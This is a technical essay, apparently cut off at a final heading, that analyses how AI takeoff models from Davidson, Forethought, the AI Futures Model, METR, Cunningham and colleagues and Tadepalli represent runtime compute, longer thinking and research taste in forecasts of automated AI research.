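When an automated researcher's thinking takes little compute, its ideas need to be only slightly better to make up for the compute taken from experiments. But a researcher with ideas 5% better than anyone else's would still slow progress if it took a tenth of the experiment compute. In METR's runs on the NanoGPT speedrun, tokens made up about 10–30% of the cost of most runs, which would mean the ideas had to be between 8% and 28% better.

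The argument is strongest when people already supply enough good ideas to keep the chips in use. An automated researcher could also write and debug the code for experiments, but according to the essay this probably wouldn't help much, because researchers spend more time working out why an idea failed than writing code. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, experiment compute and inference compute are separate inputs to research, and a shortage of either can hold back progress if the other inputs can't make up for it.

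The main reply is that an automated researcher can choose experiments as well as suggest them. Suppose a team has a long list of ideas, of which 10% would succeed, and each experiment costs $1,000 of chip time. With $100,000, it can test 100 ideas and expect ten successes. Now suppose it first spends $50 per idea on inference to predict the result, then tests only the more promising half. If that half contains 80% of the successful ideas, each idea costs $550 on average, and the same budget covers 182 ideas and yields about 14.5 successes, 45% more than without the predictions.

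The prediction has to be good enough to justify its cost. If the model chose at random, the tested half would contain 50% of the successes, and the team would get about nine instead of ten. Making inference ten times cheaper would raise the 14.5 successes to about 16, a modest gain compared with that from having a useful predictor.

Chen and colleagues propose training models to make such predictions, so that expensive experiments can focus on the most promising ideas. They also suggest improving how an agent decides when to stop an experiment, and finding short tests that reliably predict the results of long ones.

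TasteVal gives some evidence that models can already save experiment compute. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.30 is equivalent to saving about 57% of the best human expert's chip time. But a full run cost $282, and at $3 an hour the 40 hours of chip time would account for only $120. Saving 57% of that, or about $68, would not pay for the remaining $162, which was spent mostly on running the models.

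The balance could be very different for larger experiments, because thinking about an experiment doesn't necessarily cost more when the experiment is bigger. If the same percentage saving applied to a project with $100,000 of chip time, it would be worth $57,000, enough to pay for hundreds of times as much thinking. Nobody has shown that the saving carries over. TasteVal's experiments are small, and a company has the fewest past results to learn from for its largest experiments.

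## How do existing takeoff models treat runtime compute?

A company that divides its chips between thinking and testing needs some idea of what each adds to progress. Anyone who models takeoff faces the same problem, and most of the models start from one equation in growth economics:

d*S*/d*t* = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1−β)

Here *S* is the level of software, *a* is a constant, and *R* is the research input, the labour and compute used to find improvements. The parallelisation exponent λ is below 1 to allow for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The models differ mainly in what they include in *R*, and runtime compute usually enters as the number of AI researchers it can run.

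### Davidson's two requirements for each task

The Full Takeoff Model simulates AI progress and its effect on the economy. Davidson presents it in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) and discusses the report's lessons in a much shorter piece, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. The model divides cognitive work into dozens of tasks, each with two requirements. The *training requirement* is the compute needed to train an AI that can do the task. The *runtime requirement* is the number of operations per second the AI needs while it works.

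Davidson states the requirements in terms of 2020 algorithms, so better software counts as extra compute:

effective training compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × software multiplier

In Davidson's model, AI can perform a task once the largest training run uses enough compute to meet that task's requirement. His median guess for AGI, which he defines as AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, is 10³⁶ operations. In a summary published by Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, he guesses that performing all tasks takes 10,000 times as much training compute as performing 20% of them. The model's median estimate of the time between those two points is three years.

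Runtime compute determines how many AIs can work at once:

number of AGIs = available operations per second ÷ operations per second for one AGI

Davidson starts by assuming that one AGI needs 10¹⁷ operations per second, so hardware that performs 10²² can run 100,000 AGIs. In research, he counts each AGI as 60 people, multiplying a factor of 3 for not needing sleep or leisure, 2 for better motivation, and 10 for thinking faster. The factor of 10 follows from the parallelisation exponent. If the exponent is two-thirds, 1,000 researchers working side by side count as 1,000^(2/3), or 100, while one researcher who thinks 1,000 times as fast counts as 1,000, which is 10 times as much.

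More AIs then speed up research. In Davidson's medium scenario, going from 20% to 100% automation takes 5 years with this feedback and 14 years without it. But in the model's standard form, training determines which tasks an AI can do, and runtime compute affects only how much work gets done. If AI can perform half of all tasks but there is only enough compute to run one copy, Davidson counts those tasks as ones AI can perform but not as fully automated.

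### The option to trade runtime for training

The report also has a section on the option of trading off runtime compute and training compute, where an AI can use more compute at runtime to perform a task it had too little training for. Davidson had therefore considered the link well before o1 was released.

A reviewer's comments, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, quote Davidson's view that the evidence typically supports the trade for "at least a few OOMs [orders of magnitude], but no more without additional tricks". Davidson thought a theoretical argument might support the trade almost without limit, but the reviewer's own analysis capped it at about three orders of magnitude.

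The option was switched off in the version the reviewer saw. The reviewer rated this a serious problem, because the results were very sensitive to the setting and developers would almost certainly make the trade in practice.

At Ord's exchange rate, 1,000 times more runtime compute replaces 100 times more training compute. The training requirement for AGI would then fall from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations, while the runtime requirement would rise from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ operations per second. In one of the report's examples, effective training compute grows about threefold a year. At that rate, AGI would arrive about four years earlier, by this rough calculation.

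Whether those AGIs would be useful depends on how many the developer could run. The table assumes that the training run takes a year and that the developer then uses the same chips to run AGIs. It also assumes that better software helps with running AGIs as much as with training them.

| Training requirement for AGI | AGIs without the trade | AGIs with the trade |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ operations | 300 billion | 3 million |
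| 10³⁰ operations | 300,000 | 3 |

In the first row, the chips could run far more AGIs than there are people, so giving up most of them to get AGI four years earlier looks worthwhile. In the second row, the trade leaves three AGIs, which together are equivalent to 180 human researchers. Trading runtime compute for training compute therefore brings takeoff forward mainly when AGI takes an enormous amount of compute to train. Davidson also notes that when training requirements are low, there may not be enough runtime compute to automate the tasks AI can perform.

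The reviewer also thought that a new "chain of thought" method might quickly take AI to full automation. The usual measures of algorithmic progress would miss such a method, because they track how much less compute a model needs for the same result. Davidson expected some software progress to let AI do things that it previously couldn't have done with almost any amount of time to think.

### Why Davidson separated efficiency from capability

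In an appendix, Davidson estimates the chance of a software intelligence explosion. He begins with a case in which the only improvement is that AI systems need less compute to run. Between 2012 and 2017, the compute needed to run an image classifier of a given accuracy fell 18-fold, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. The number of computer vision researchers grew by about 19% a year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of researchers gives an *r* of about 2.9.

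He then lowers this estimate of *r* in stages to about 1, because research on this problem probably grew faster than the field as a whole, some of the gains were probably one-off, and returns should fall as software approaches its limits. With *r* near the threshold of 1, he puts the chance of acceleration from efficiency alone at about 50%.

Allowing the AIs to become more capable as well raises the chance to about 85%. It falls to about 65% after accounting for two possible bottlenecks: experiments need compute, and software progress may depend on growing hardware. Capability gains therefore account for most of the rise above an even chance.

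This separation is harder to maintain if a company can use an efficiency gain to let its automated researchers think longer and do better work. Some of the progress in the 50% case would then belong in the 85% case.

Longer thinking would also affect Davidson's argument about experiments. He assumes that the compute an experiment needs is proportional to the compute needed to run the system being tested. When efficiency doubles, each experiment needs half as much compute, so researchers can run twice as many on the same chips. But if the new system thinks ten times as long on each problem, testing it at full effort takes ten times as much compute, which more than cancels the saving. Davidson makes a similar point about more capable models, which may need more compute to run.

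### Software as a single quantity

Eth and Davidson (2025) argued that software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware, basing their case mainly on estimates of *r*. Davidson and Houlden then simulated how fast and how far it might go in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation starts when AI can do all AI research. It uses the growth equation above and two others:

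*R* = (*bL*)^α × (*cC*)^(1−α)

*L* = *dS*

*L* is the cognitive labour that goes into research, *C* is experiment compute, and *b*, *c* and *d* are constants. Total hardware doesn't grow, so labour increases only when software improves, and it increases in proportion. Runtime compute enters the model through software, which Davidson and Houlden define to include algorithms, data, fine-tuning, the programs around an AI model, and "inference-time techniques like o1".

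Combined, the equations give a software growth rate proportional to *S*^(λα−β). Progress accelerates if λα exceeds β, that is, if *r* = λα/β is above 1. The median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which gives an *r* of 1.2. With these values, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before. In the full simulation, *r* falls as software approaches its limits.

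The equations don't include the number of tokens a researcher uses on a problem. Suppose a new reasoning method improves each researcher's work but takes more compute. *S* doubles if the company's chips now produce research worth twice as much in total, and stays the same if the extra compute cancels out the benefit. The model can therefore represent the net gain from longer thinking, but someone has to estimate that gain outside the model. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they don't separate capability gains from inference gains. As far as they can tell, this doesn't bias their results in a particular direction.

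Their estimate of *r* nonetheless depends on what they assume about such techniques:

| Consideration | Median *r* after including it |
|---|---|
| Progress in training image models efficiently | 1.4 |
| Training efficiency can be used to get a more capable model | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other techniques applied after pre-training | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| The scale of hardware no longer grows | 1.7 |
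| Improvements become harder to find | 1.2 |

The third row includes the techniques behind o1 and raises *r* by a factor of 1.45. Davidson and Houlden say these techniques could allow faster thinking but may have strongly diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. If that factor were 1 and the later reductions stayed in proportion, the final value would be about 0.8 and progress would slow down. A rough judgment about a group of techniques that includes longer reasoning is therefore enough to move the median across the threshold, though the difference is small compared with their full range for *r*.

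They also estimate *r* for the case in which software improvements only make AI cheaper to run. Starting again from 1.4, they convert training efficiency into runtime efficiency. By their reading of the Chinchilla study, which examined how to divide training compute between model size and data, a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes a model two to four times cheaper to run. This lowers *r* to about 1. Adding techniques such as distillation and pruning gives a range of 1 to 2, so they consider acceleration fairly likely even without capability gains.

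This range leaves out the last three reductions in the table, so it is not directly comparable with 1.2. Applying them in the same proportions would give about 0.3 to 0.6, which is too low for acceleration. Whether researchers improve in quality would then matter more than the published range suggests.

### Counting a better researcher as many copies

Davidson and Houlden measure software with a single number by converting quality into quantity. They count any improvement as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies in parallel would.

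In this takeoff model, a doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software when a company uses it to train a more capable AI. The figure of two lies between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. A tenfold rise in effective training compute is therefore equivalent to a 100-fold rise in the number of copies. Multiplying the number of copies by *N* multiplies the pace of progress by *N*^λα, or *N*^0.3 with the median values, so a 100-fold rise makes progress about four times as fast.

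One objection is that a much better researcher may be able to do things that no number of average ones can. Hiring another thousand average researchers doesn't help if the problem needs an insight that none of them would ever have.

Davidson accepts that this is true of large differences in ability. He measures a small difference and extrapolates from it. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above average is worth three average ones, and that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further standard deviation has the same effect, a researcher who makes progress ten times as fast is about 5.7 standard deviations above average and counts as about 500 copies. 500 average researchers might never match that person. But the model also makes the unrealistic assumption that tripling the number of copies always speeds up progress by the same factor, however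 many there already are. Davidson hopes the two errors roughly cancel out.

They can cancel only if most of the growth in "copies" comes from better researchers, and if greater ability keeps producing gains at the same rate. A company that uses cheaper inference to run many more ordinary copies would get less than the takeoff model predicts, because adding copies has diminishing returns in practice. A company that spends the saving on longer thinking might also get less, since the gains from thinking tend to level off for a given AI model.

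The conversion is also uncertain. Davidson checked it against a survey of researchers at AI companies and found that a tenfold rise in effective compute would make progress 2.2 times as fast, rather than four times. By the same formula, the rise would be worth about 14 times as many copies, rather than 100 times as many. Using this weaker conversion in the table's steps would lower the median *r* to about 0.7.

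Davidson and Houlden distinguish extra copies from extra speed only when they estimate how much research speeds up once AI takes it over. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that each think 30 times as fast. With their median values, the extra copies speed up progress by a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the extra speed by a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5. Together these give a speedup of about 15, although the simulation uses a more cautious median of 8. After that, the model represents every gain as additional copies, with no separate choice between more copies, faster thinking and longer thinking.

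### Taste and labour in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by forecasters involved in AI 2027, avoids much of this conversion by treating research taste separately from coding. It has five main steps:

1. **Labour on each coding task.** This is the number of people working on the task plus the runtime compute for automated coders, multiplied by how efficiently they use it. The efficiency rises with effective compute once AI can do the task.
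2. **Total coding labour.** The model combines the tasks and raises the total to a power of about 0.5, so four times as many coders count as twice as much labour.
3. **Experiment throughput.** This combines coding labour with experiment compute. A shortage of either limits the benefit of having more of the other.
4. **Research effort.** This is experiment throughput multiplied by research taste.
5. **Software progress.** The growth equation turns research effort into better software, which raises effective compute and starts the cycle again.

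Runtime compute enters in the first step, and the later steps reduce its effect. If AI does all the coding, 100 times as much runtime compute gives ten times as much labour after the second step. If coding labour and experiment compute have equal weight in the third step, and experiment compute stays the same, throughput then rises by a factor of only about 2.9.

Taste multiplies throughput and isn't subject to these reductions. The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile a taste of 3.7, so the second makes 3.7 times as much progress from the same experiments. An AI's taste, measured in standard deviations above the human median, rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, so an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have a taste of about 45, although the model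 caps taste. Adding more average researchers can't produce this improvement, so the objection to Davidson and Houlden's conversion is weaker here.

Taste alone can cause acceleration if it grows faster with effective compute than new ideas become harder to find. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, this happens in 38% of simulations. In the model, his median time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is about five years. His overall estimate is about two years, partly because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

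In this model, a company can't improve its AIs' research taste by using more runtime compute. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and automated coders, and none goes to the thinking behind research decisions. An AI's taste is therefore the same whether it considers an experiment for a minute or a week.

To make taste depend on the runtime budget, a model would first need an estimate of how much an AI's decisions improve when it thinks for longer. The closest evidence is TasteVal, in which Claude Opus 5 used experiment compute about 2.2 times as efficiently at maximum effort as at low effort. The AI Futures Model raises experiment compute to a power of about 0.65 before using it to calculate throughput, so a 2.2-fold efficiency gain corresponds to at most a 1.7-fold improvement in taste. On a logarithmic scale, that is about two-fifths of the gap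 in taste between the median researcher and one at the 99.9th percentile. TasteVal's wide margins of error would also apply to this estimate.

The company would also need to choose the size of a separate compute budget for research decisions. A large budget could be worthwhile if one decision determines the use of thousands of chips, but not if it concerns a five-minute test. The benefit would also need an upper limit. If taste comes largely from experience of past experiments, longer thinking soon adds little, and the experience goes out of date as research moves on. Wang and colleagues' prediction test fits this, since records of past experiments helped Opus 5 much more than extra thinking did.

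The model may already count some runtime compute as effective compute, because the forecasters estimate effective compute partly from METR's time horizons. If time horizons have grown partly because of higher spending, as Ord suggested is possible, the model would count that gain as better training and raise taste accordingly.

### METR's combined measure of efficiency

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters to eight. Thomas Kwa, who built it, uses two main equations:

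d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(*CS*) − log *E*))

In this model, *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, *E* is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation spreads as AI improves.

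In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks AI can't yet do. When AI has automated half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and at 90% it gets ten times as much. Kwa also gives a formula for AI labour, *CS*/*f* on each automated task, but the amount of AI labour doesn't affect progress because he assumes AI works so much faster than people that automated tasks are never the bottleneck. Ten times as many AI workers would therefore not speed up research in the model, and neither would better work on the tasks they already do.

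Kwa assumes that "training and inference efficiency improve at the same rate", so *S* represents both. This keeps the model simple, but the two rates may differ. He starts with both improving fivefold a year. By Davidson and Houlden's reading of the Chinchilla study, a fivefold gain in training efficiency would make a model 2.2 to 5 times cheaper to run, before counting techniques that reduce running costs directly.

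The difference matters because automation depends on what AI can do. Suppose AI has automated 40% of research tasks, compute doesn't grow, and *v* is in the middle of METR's range. If *S* rises fivefold, the automated share rises to 54%. But *S* is an average, so the same rise could come from a tenfold gain in training efficiency and a 2.5-fold gain in runtime efficiency, or the reverse. If only training efficiency increases what AI can do, the share would rise to 60% with the tenfold training gain and 48% with the 2.5-fold one.

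Treating the two efficiencies as one also hides the possibility of trading one for the other. Suppose inference becomes ten times more efficient while training efficiency stays the same, and the company uses the gain to let its AI think ten times as long. At Ord's exchange rate, this is equivalent to about 4.6 times as much training compute, which would raise the automated share from 40% to 53%. METR's model can't represent this change because it has no separate variable for runtime efficiency or for the length of thinking.

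The amount of thinking each worker can do also depends on how fast automation spreads. In the average simulation, compute per human or AI coder falls because automation adds workers faster than the company adds chips. That would leave less compute for long thinking on each task, unless inference became more efficient at the same time.

Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, not of how takeoff would proceed afterwards. Its median date for 99% automation is 2032. The model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, and Kwa says takeoff could be faster than it predicts if superhuman taste made research much more efficient.

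### Where runtime compute enters each model

The models in the table mostly use runtime compute to determine the amount of AI labour, although Cunningham and colleagues' model includes inference compute as a separate input to research. Only Davidson's 2023 model has an explicit option for improving an AI's abilities with more runtime compute.

| Model | Runtime variable | What quality depends on | What it leaves out |
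|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023), standard form | Operations per second needed for each AI | Effective training compute | Longer thinking as a way to do harder tasks |
| Davidson (2023), with the trade-off on | The same, but higher when runtime replaces training | Training and runtime compute, within a limit | How the limit and exchange rate vary between tasks |
| Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden | None separately, since labour is proportional to software | The overall level of software, converted into parallel copies | The number of tokens each researcher uses |
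| AI Futures Model | Compute for automated coders | Effective training compute, which determines taste | Runtime compute for research decisions |
| METR | AI labour, which has no effect on progress | Effective compute, which determines the automated share | Different rates of training and runtime efficiency, and separate research taste |

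## How can researcher quality bought with inference be written into a takeoff model?

Takeoff models usually assume that as its inference compute grows, a company runs more instances of its AI rather than giving each instance more compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) states this assumption directly. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the number of copies by multiplying inference compute by algorithm quality and dividing by a constant. A footnote considers AI that also gets more intelligent as effective training compute grows, but the calculation does not account for copies thinking longer.

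To include longer thinking, a takeoff model needs a function that gives the quality of an automated researcher's work at each runtime budget. The shape of that function matters more than whether the model includes one, as a small example shows.

### An illustrative model

The model in this example is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A company has *K* chips, and each chip runs *B* streams of work at once, so *B* stands for runtime efficiency. Each automated researcher uses *s* streams in parallel, for instance to try several approaches to a problem and keep the best. The company therefore has *BK*/*s* researchers. The quality of each one's work is *q*(*s*), which is 1 when *s* is 1. Research input is then

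*R* = (*BK*/*s*)^λ × *q*(*s*)

The parallelisation exponent λ is 0.5 here, close to the values in existing takeoff models. It applies to the number of researchers but not to their quality. If each researcher uses four streams instead of one, the company has a quarter as many researchers, which halves the factor for researcher numbers. The change helps only if their work becomes more than twice as good.

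Suppose first that *q* = 1 + ln *s*, so that every doubling of thinking adds the same amount to quality. The newer models in METR's NanoGPT speedrun runs roughly fit this pattern, making similar gains each time spending doubled. Research input is then highest at *s* = 2.7, where quality is 2 and the first factor is divided by √2.7. This gives 21% more research input than one stream per researcher.

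The best *s* does not depend on *B*. At any budget, 1% more thinking lowers research input by λ% because the company can run fewer researchers, but it also raises quality by 1/(1 + ln *s*)%. These effects balance when 1 + ln *s* = 1/λ, whether the company has a thousand streams or a million. With λ = 0.5, a tenfold gain in *B* therefore multiplies research input by √10, or about 3.2, as it would if longer thinking did not improve quality.

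Now suppose that *q* = *s*^0.7, so that ten times as much thinking makes the work five times as good. Each extra 1% of thinking raises quality by 0.7%, while the resulting cut in the number of researchers lowers research input by only 0.5%, so more thinking always raises research input overall. The company therefore runs as few researchers as it can, say 100 because it has 100 separate projects, and puts every further gain in *B* into quality. A tenfold gain in *B* then multiplies research input by 5.0. This continues until thinking stops helping, assumed in the table to be at *s* = 100.

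| Streams (*BK*) | Research input if thinking adds nothing | With *q* = 1 + ln *s* | With *q* = *s*^0.7, up to *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 38 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 121 | 251 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 384 | 794 |

In the last column, the first tenfold gain multiplies research input by 5.0 and the second by only 3.2, because by then the company has reached the limit on thinking and can only add researchers.

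The difference between the two functions matters once research improves *B*. Suppose the growth rate of *B* is proportional to *R*/*B*^0.6, with the division included because improvements get harder to find. If thinking adds nothing, each doubling of *B* takes about 7% longer than the one before. With the logarithmic function, each doubling takes 18% less time than it would if thinking added nothing, but still 7% longer than the one before. With *q* = *s*^0.7, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. Progress therefore accelerates until thinking reaches its limit, then slows.

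The link between runtime compute and quality therefore changes the strength of the feedback for as long as 1% more thinking raises quality by more than λ%. If the gain falls below λ% at a budget the company can afford, the link changes only the level of research.

### How the result depends on the assumptions

TasteVal is one of the few sources of data on *q*(*s*) for research decisions, but its results are too imprecise to distinguish the two cases. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, the model used experiment compute 1.38 times as efficiently for 53% more total cost. If the whole cost counts as thinking, 1% more thinking improved efficiency by about 0.76%, which is above 0.5%, but the confidence interval runs from about −0.4% to 1.8%. The 0.76% estimate is also probably too high, because the total cost includes chips and a programming agent,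 so spending on thinking alone must have grown by more than 53%.

The result also depends on leaving quality outside the parallelisation exponent. Better researchers might duplicate one another's work as much as ordinary ones do, for example if they all converge on the same best idea. Research input would then be (*q*(*s*) × *BK*/*s*)^λ, and longer thinking would increase it only if quality rose faster than the number of streams. It doesn't in either example, so the company would never use more than one stream per researcher.

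Modelers often limit thinking as a precaution. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation and economic growth, caps the trade between inference and training compute at five orders of magnitude. But better AI models may be able to use larger thinking budgets, which would raise the limit. In the last column of the table, raising it from 100 streams to 1,000 would multiply research input by a further factor of 1.6 once the company has enough chips. Part of the benefit of longer thinking would then come from training progress rather than runtime efficiency.

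Adding researchers may also stop helping beyond some number. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to the standard assumption that every doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. A factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers joined it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Trammell argues that the available tools and methods of coordination limit how many researchers can work usefully at once, and that raising this limit is itself a research problem.

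If only a limited number of researchers can work usefully at once, even logarithmic returns to thinking strengthen the feedback. Suppose the limit is 1,000 researchers and the number of streams rises from 10,000 to 100,000. If thinking adds nothing, research input doesn't change. If each researcher's quality is *q* = 1 + ln *s*, where *s* is the number of streams per researcher, raising *s* from 10 to 100 increases research input by 70%. The next tenfold increase adds only 41%, so the effect weakens as thinking grows.

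### Thinking for longer in sequence

A researcher can also use a single stream and think *s* times as long about each problem. The company keeps all *BK* researchers, but if thinking takes up most of their time, each finishes only 1/*s* as many problems a year. Research input becomes

(*BK*)^λ × *q*(*s*)/*s*

Extra thinking in sequence divides the company's output by *s* instead of *s*^λ. Thinking ten times as much therefore cuts output by a factor of 10 in sequence, compared with 3.2 in parallel. The parallel loss is smaller because having a tenth as many researchers also removes duplicated work, whereas slowing every researcher tenfold delays everything tenfold.

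That delay is not worthwhile under either example function. With *s* = 10, research input falls by half if *q* = *s*^0.7, and by two-thirds if *q* = 1 + ln *s*. Thinking in sequence might improve quality faster than thinking in parallel, since a researcher can build on earlier steps, but quality would have to grow at least in proportion to thinking time to make up for the delay.

Serial thinking slows a project much less when researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Suppose a project takes one hour of thinking and 99 hours of experiments, and other researchers use the stream during the wait. Increasing the thinking to ten hours lengthens the project by only 9%. The main drawback is that the same streams support about a ninth as many researchers, though λ reduces the effect of this loss as before. With *q* = *s*^0.7, research input rises by about 50%. A takeoff model that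 includes serial thinking therefore also has to include how long experiments take.

Faster token generation can remove the delay from longer thinking, but working faster may be a better use of the speed. If thinking takes nearly all of a company's research time and tokens become ten times faster, working ten times as fast gives it ten times the research input, while thinking ten times as long in the same time gives it only about five times as much with *q* = *s*^0.7.

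### Cunningham and colleagues' condition

Cunningham and colleagues start from the capability of the AI model instead of the length of its thinking. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and a fixed amount of training compute. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

1. **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be threefold a year, so the return is 1.
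2. **The response of research effort to capability.** This is the percentage by which effort rises when AI capability rises by 1%.
3. **The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and define *C* as *e* raised to the power of the index. On this scale, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%. Equivalently, a tenfold gain adds about 15 index points.

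They suggest a way to estimate the second number. If *K* is the inference compute used for research, the number of effective researchers is

*N* = *K* × *C*^γ

The exponent γ sets how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. If a company divides its budget well, each input raises research effort in proportion to its share of spending. For example, if inference accounts for 20% of research spending, 1% more effective researchers means 0.2% more research effort. The condition then becomes

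(return to research) × γ × (inference share of R&D spending) × 6.5 > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3, based on Villalobos and Atkinson's exchange rates between training and runtime compute. Multiplying γ by 6.5 gives back the exchange rate, 1.0 to 2.0, so the scale of the capability index cancels out and the condition becomes the product of the return to research, the exchange rate and the inference share. At those exchange rates, a tenfold increase in training compute makes each unit of inference compute worth about 9 to 90 times as much.

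With a return of 1 and γ = 0.3, inference has to account for more than 51% of research spending for the product to exceed 1. With γ = 0.15, the product stays below 1 even if inference accounts for all of it. Cunningham and colleagues do not report these thresholds, which follow arithmetically from their values. They could not have checked them against real spending, because their table of evidence lists "No data available" for the inference share.

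In this formula, a high exchange rate makes acceleration easier, even though it means runtime compute is a poor substitute for training. This is because a gain in training counts as more researchers when matching it would take more inference compute. The formula also treats twice the inference compute as twice the researchers, whether the company uses it to run more copies or to let each one think longer, and it applies the same exchange rate without limit. It uses the trade between training and inference to value a better model, but it doesn't represent a company's choice of how long its automated researchers think.

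### Their own threshold and estimate

Cunningham and colleagues leave the second number open in their calibration and calculate how large it would have to be. With a return of 1, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional index point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

One rough estimate is that each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which is about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. At 15% per point, the gain would have had to be about ninefold.

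Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes a gain in people's productivity, and labour is only one input to research. On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was probably rising, so the latest index points may have been worth more than the early ones.

Under the formula with γ, a response of 9% per point would require inference to account for about 29% of research spending if γ is 0.3, and 58% if γ is 0.15. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low compared with labour and experiments. So either the fourfold gain is an overestimate or AI helps research in ways that the inference share doesn't measure, for instance by making human researchers more productive at little cost.

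The return of 1 is also uncertain because it leaves out the recent surge in inference for research, such as OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute devoted to internal coding. Suppose inference is 10% of research spending and grows 30-fold a year, while the other inputs triple. Research effort then grows about 3.8-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency still only triples, the return is 0.83 instead of 1, and every threshold rises by a fifth.

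### Letting runtime efficiency grow as well

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by training compute alone, so their main condition leaves out the extra researchers a company could run if inference became cheaper. With runtime efficiency *B* included, the number of effective researchers is *B* × *K* × *C*^γ. If *B* rises in step with training efficiency, a 1% gain in both raises this number by 6.5γ + 1 percent, instead of 6.5γ percent. The table gives the inference share of R&D spending needed for acceleration, still assuming a return of 1.

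| Growth of runtime efficiency | Share needed if γ = 0.15 | Share needed if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Over 100% | 51% |
| Half as fast as training efficiency | 68% | 41% |
| As fast as training efficiency | 51% | 34% |

If γ is low, runtime efficiency can determine whether acceleration is possible. It is convenient to assume that training and runtime efficiency improve in step, but in an appendix Cunningham and colleagues let them improve separately. In this version, better models help researchers find inference improvements, and more efficient inference then supplies more AI labour for research on training.

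An invented example shows how this loop could produce acceleration. Suppose a 1% gain in training efficiency speeds up further training improvements by 0.9%, and a 1% gain in runtime efficiency speeds up further runtime improvements by 0.8%. Neither kind of progress would accelerate alone, because both figures are below 1%. The shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.2, and their product is 0.02. Now suppose a 1% gain in either efficiency also speeds up improvements in the other by 0.2%. The product of these cross-effects is 0.04, which exceeds 0.02, so the combined system accelerates. If a 1% gain in runtime efficiency sped up training improvements by only 0.05%, the product of the cross-effects would be 0.01 and progress would slow down.

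Cunningham and colleagues think the loop through inference is currently weak, because the agents in METR's NanoGPT runs improved little with spending beyond a few thousand dollars. Those runs tested only agents working alone, so they are weaker evidence about a company in which people direct the agents and choose their projects.

### A model that requires both kinds of progress

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which runtime efficiency is essential. Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks that are complements and defines *capability* as the share of them that AI can do. *Efficiency* is the amount of useful work a unit of inference compute produces on those tasks.

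For progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff, the returns to efficiency and to capability both have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back, and if only capability improves, the company spreads a fixed amount of AI labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and the return for capability at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, and its growth rate accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

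The efficiency estimate is a weighted average of four measurements that disagree greatly. In one, the inference compute needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond fell 3.2-fold a year, which alone would give a return of about 1.4. The lowest, about 9% a year, counts only training improvements that work equally well at every scale and would give a return of about 0.1. The 49% therefore summarizes the disagreement and is not a precise probability, as Tadepalli also cautions.

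Better work on a task that AI can already do counts as a gain in efficiency here, even if most people would call it a gain in capability. Longer thinking can therefore affect both efficiency and the share of tasks AI can do. If an AI can design some experiments only when it thinks ten times as long, allowing that extra time increases the share of tasks it can do. But each of those tasks takes ten times as much inference compute, which leaves less AI labour for the rest. A version of the model that included runtime budgets would have to account for both effects.

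Tadepalli's model also leaves out experiment compute, and it never reaches full automation. It treats superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency at existing tasks, so it can't represent an explosion driven by taste.

### Counting one improvement twice

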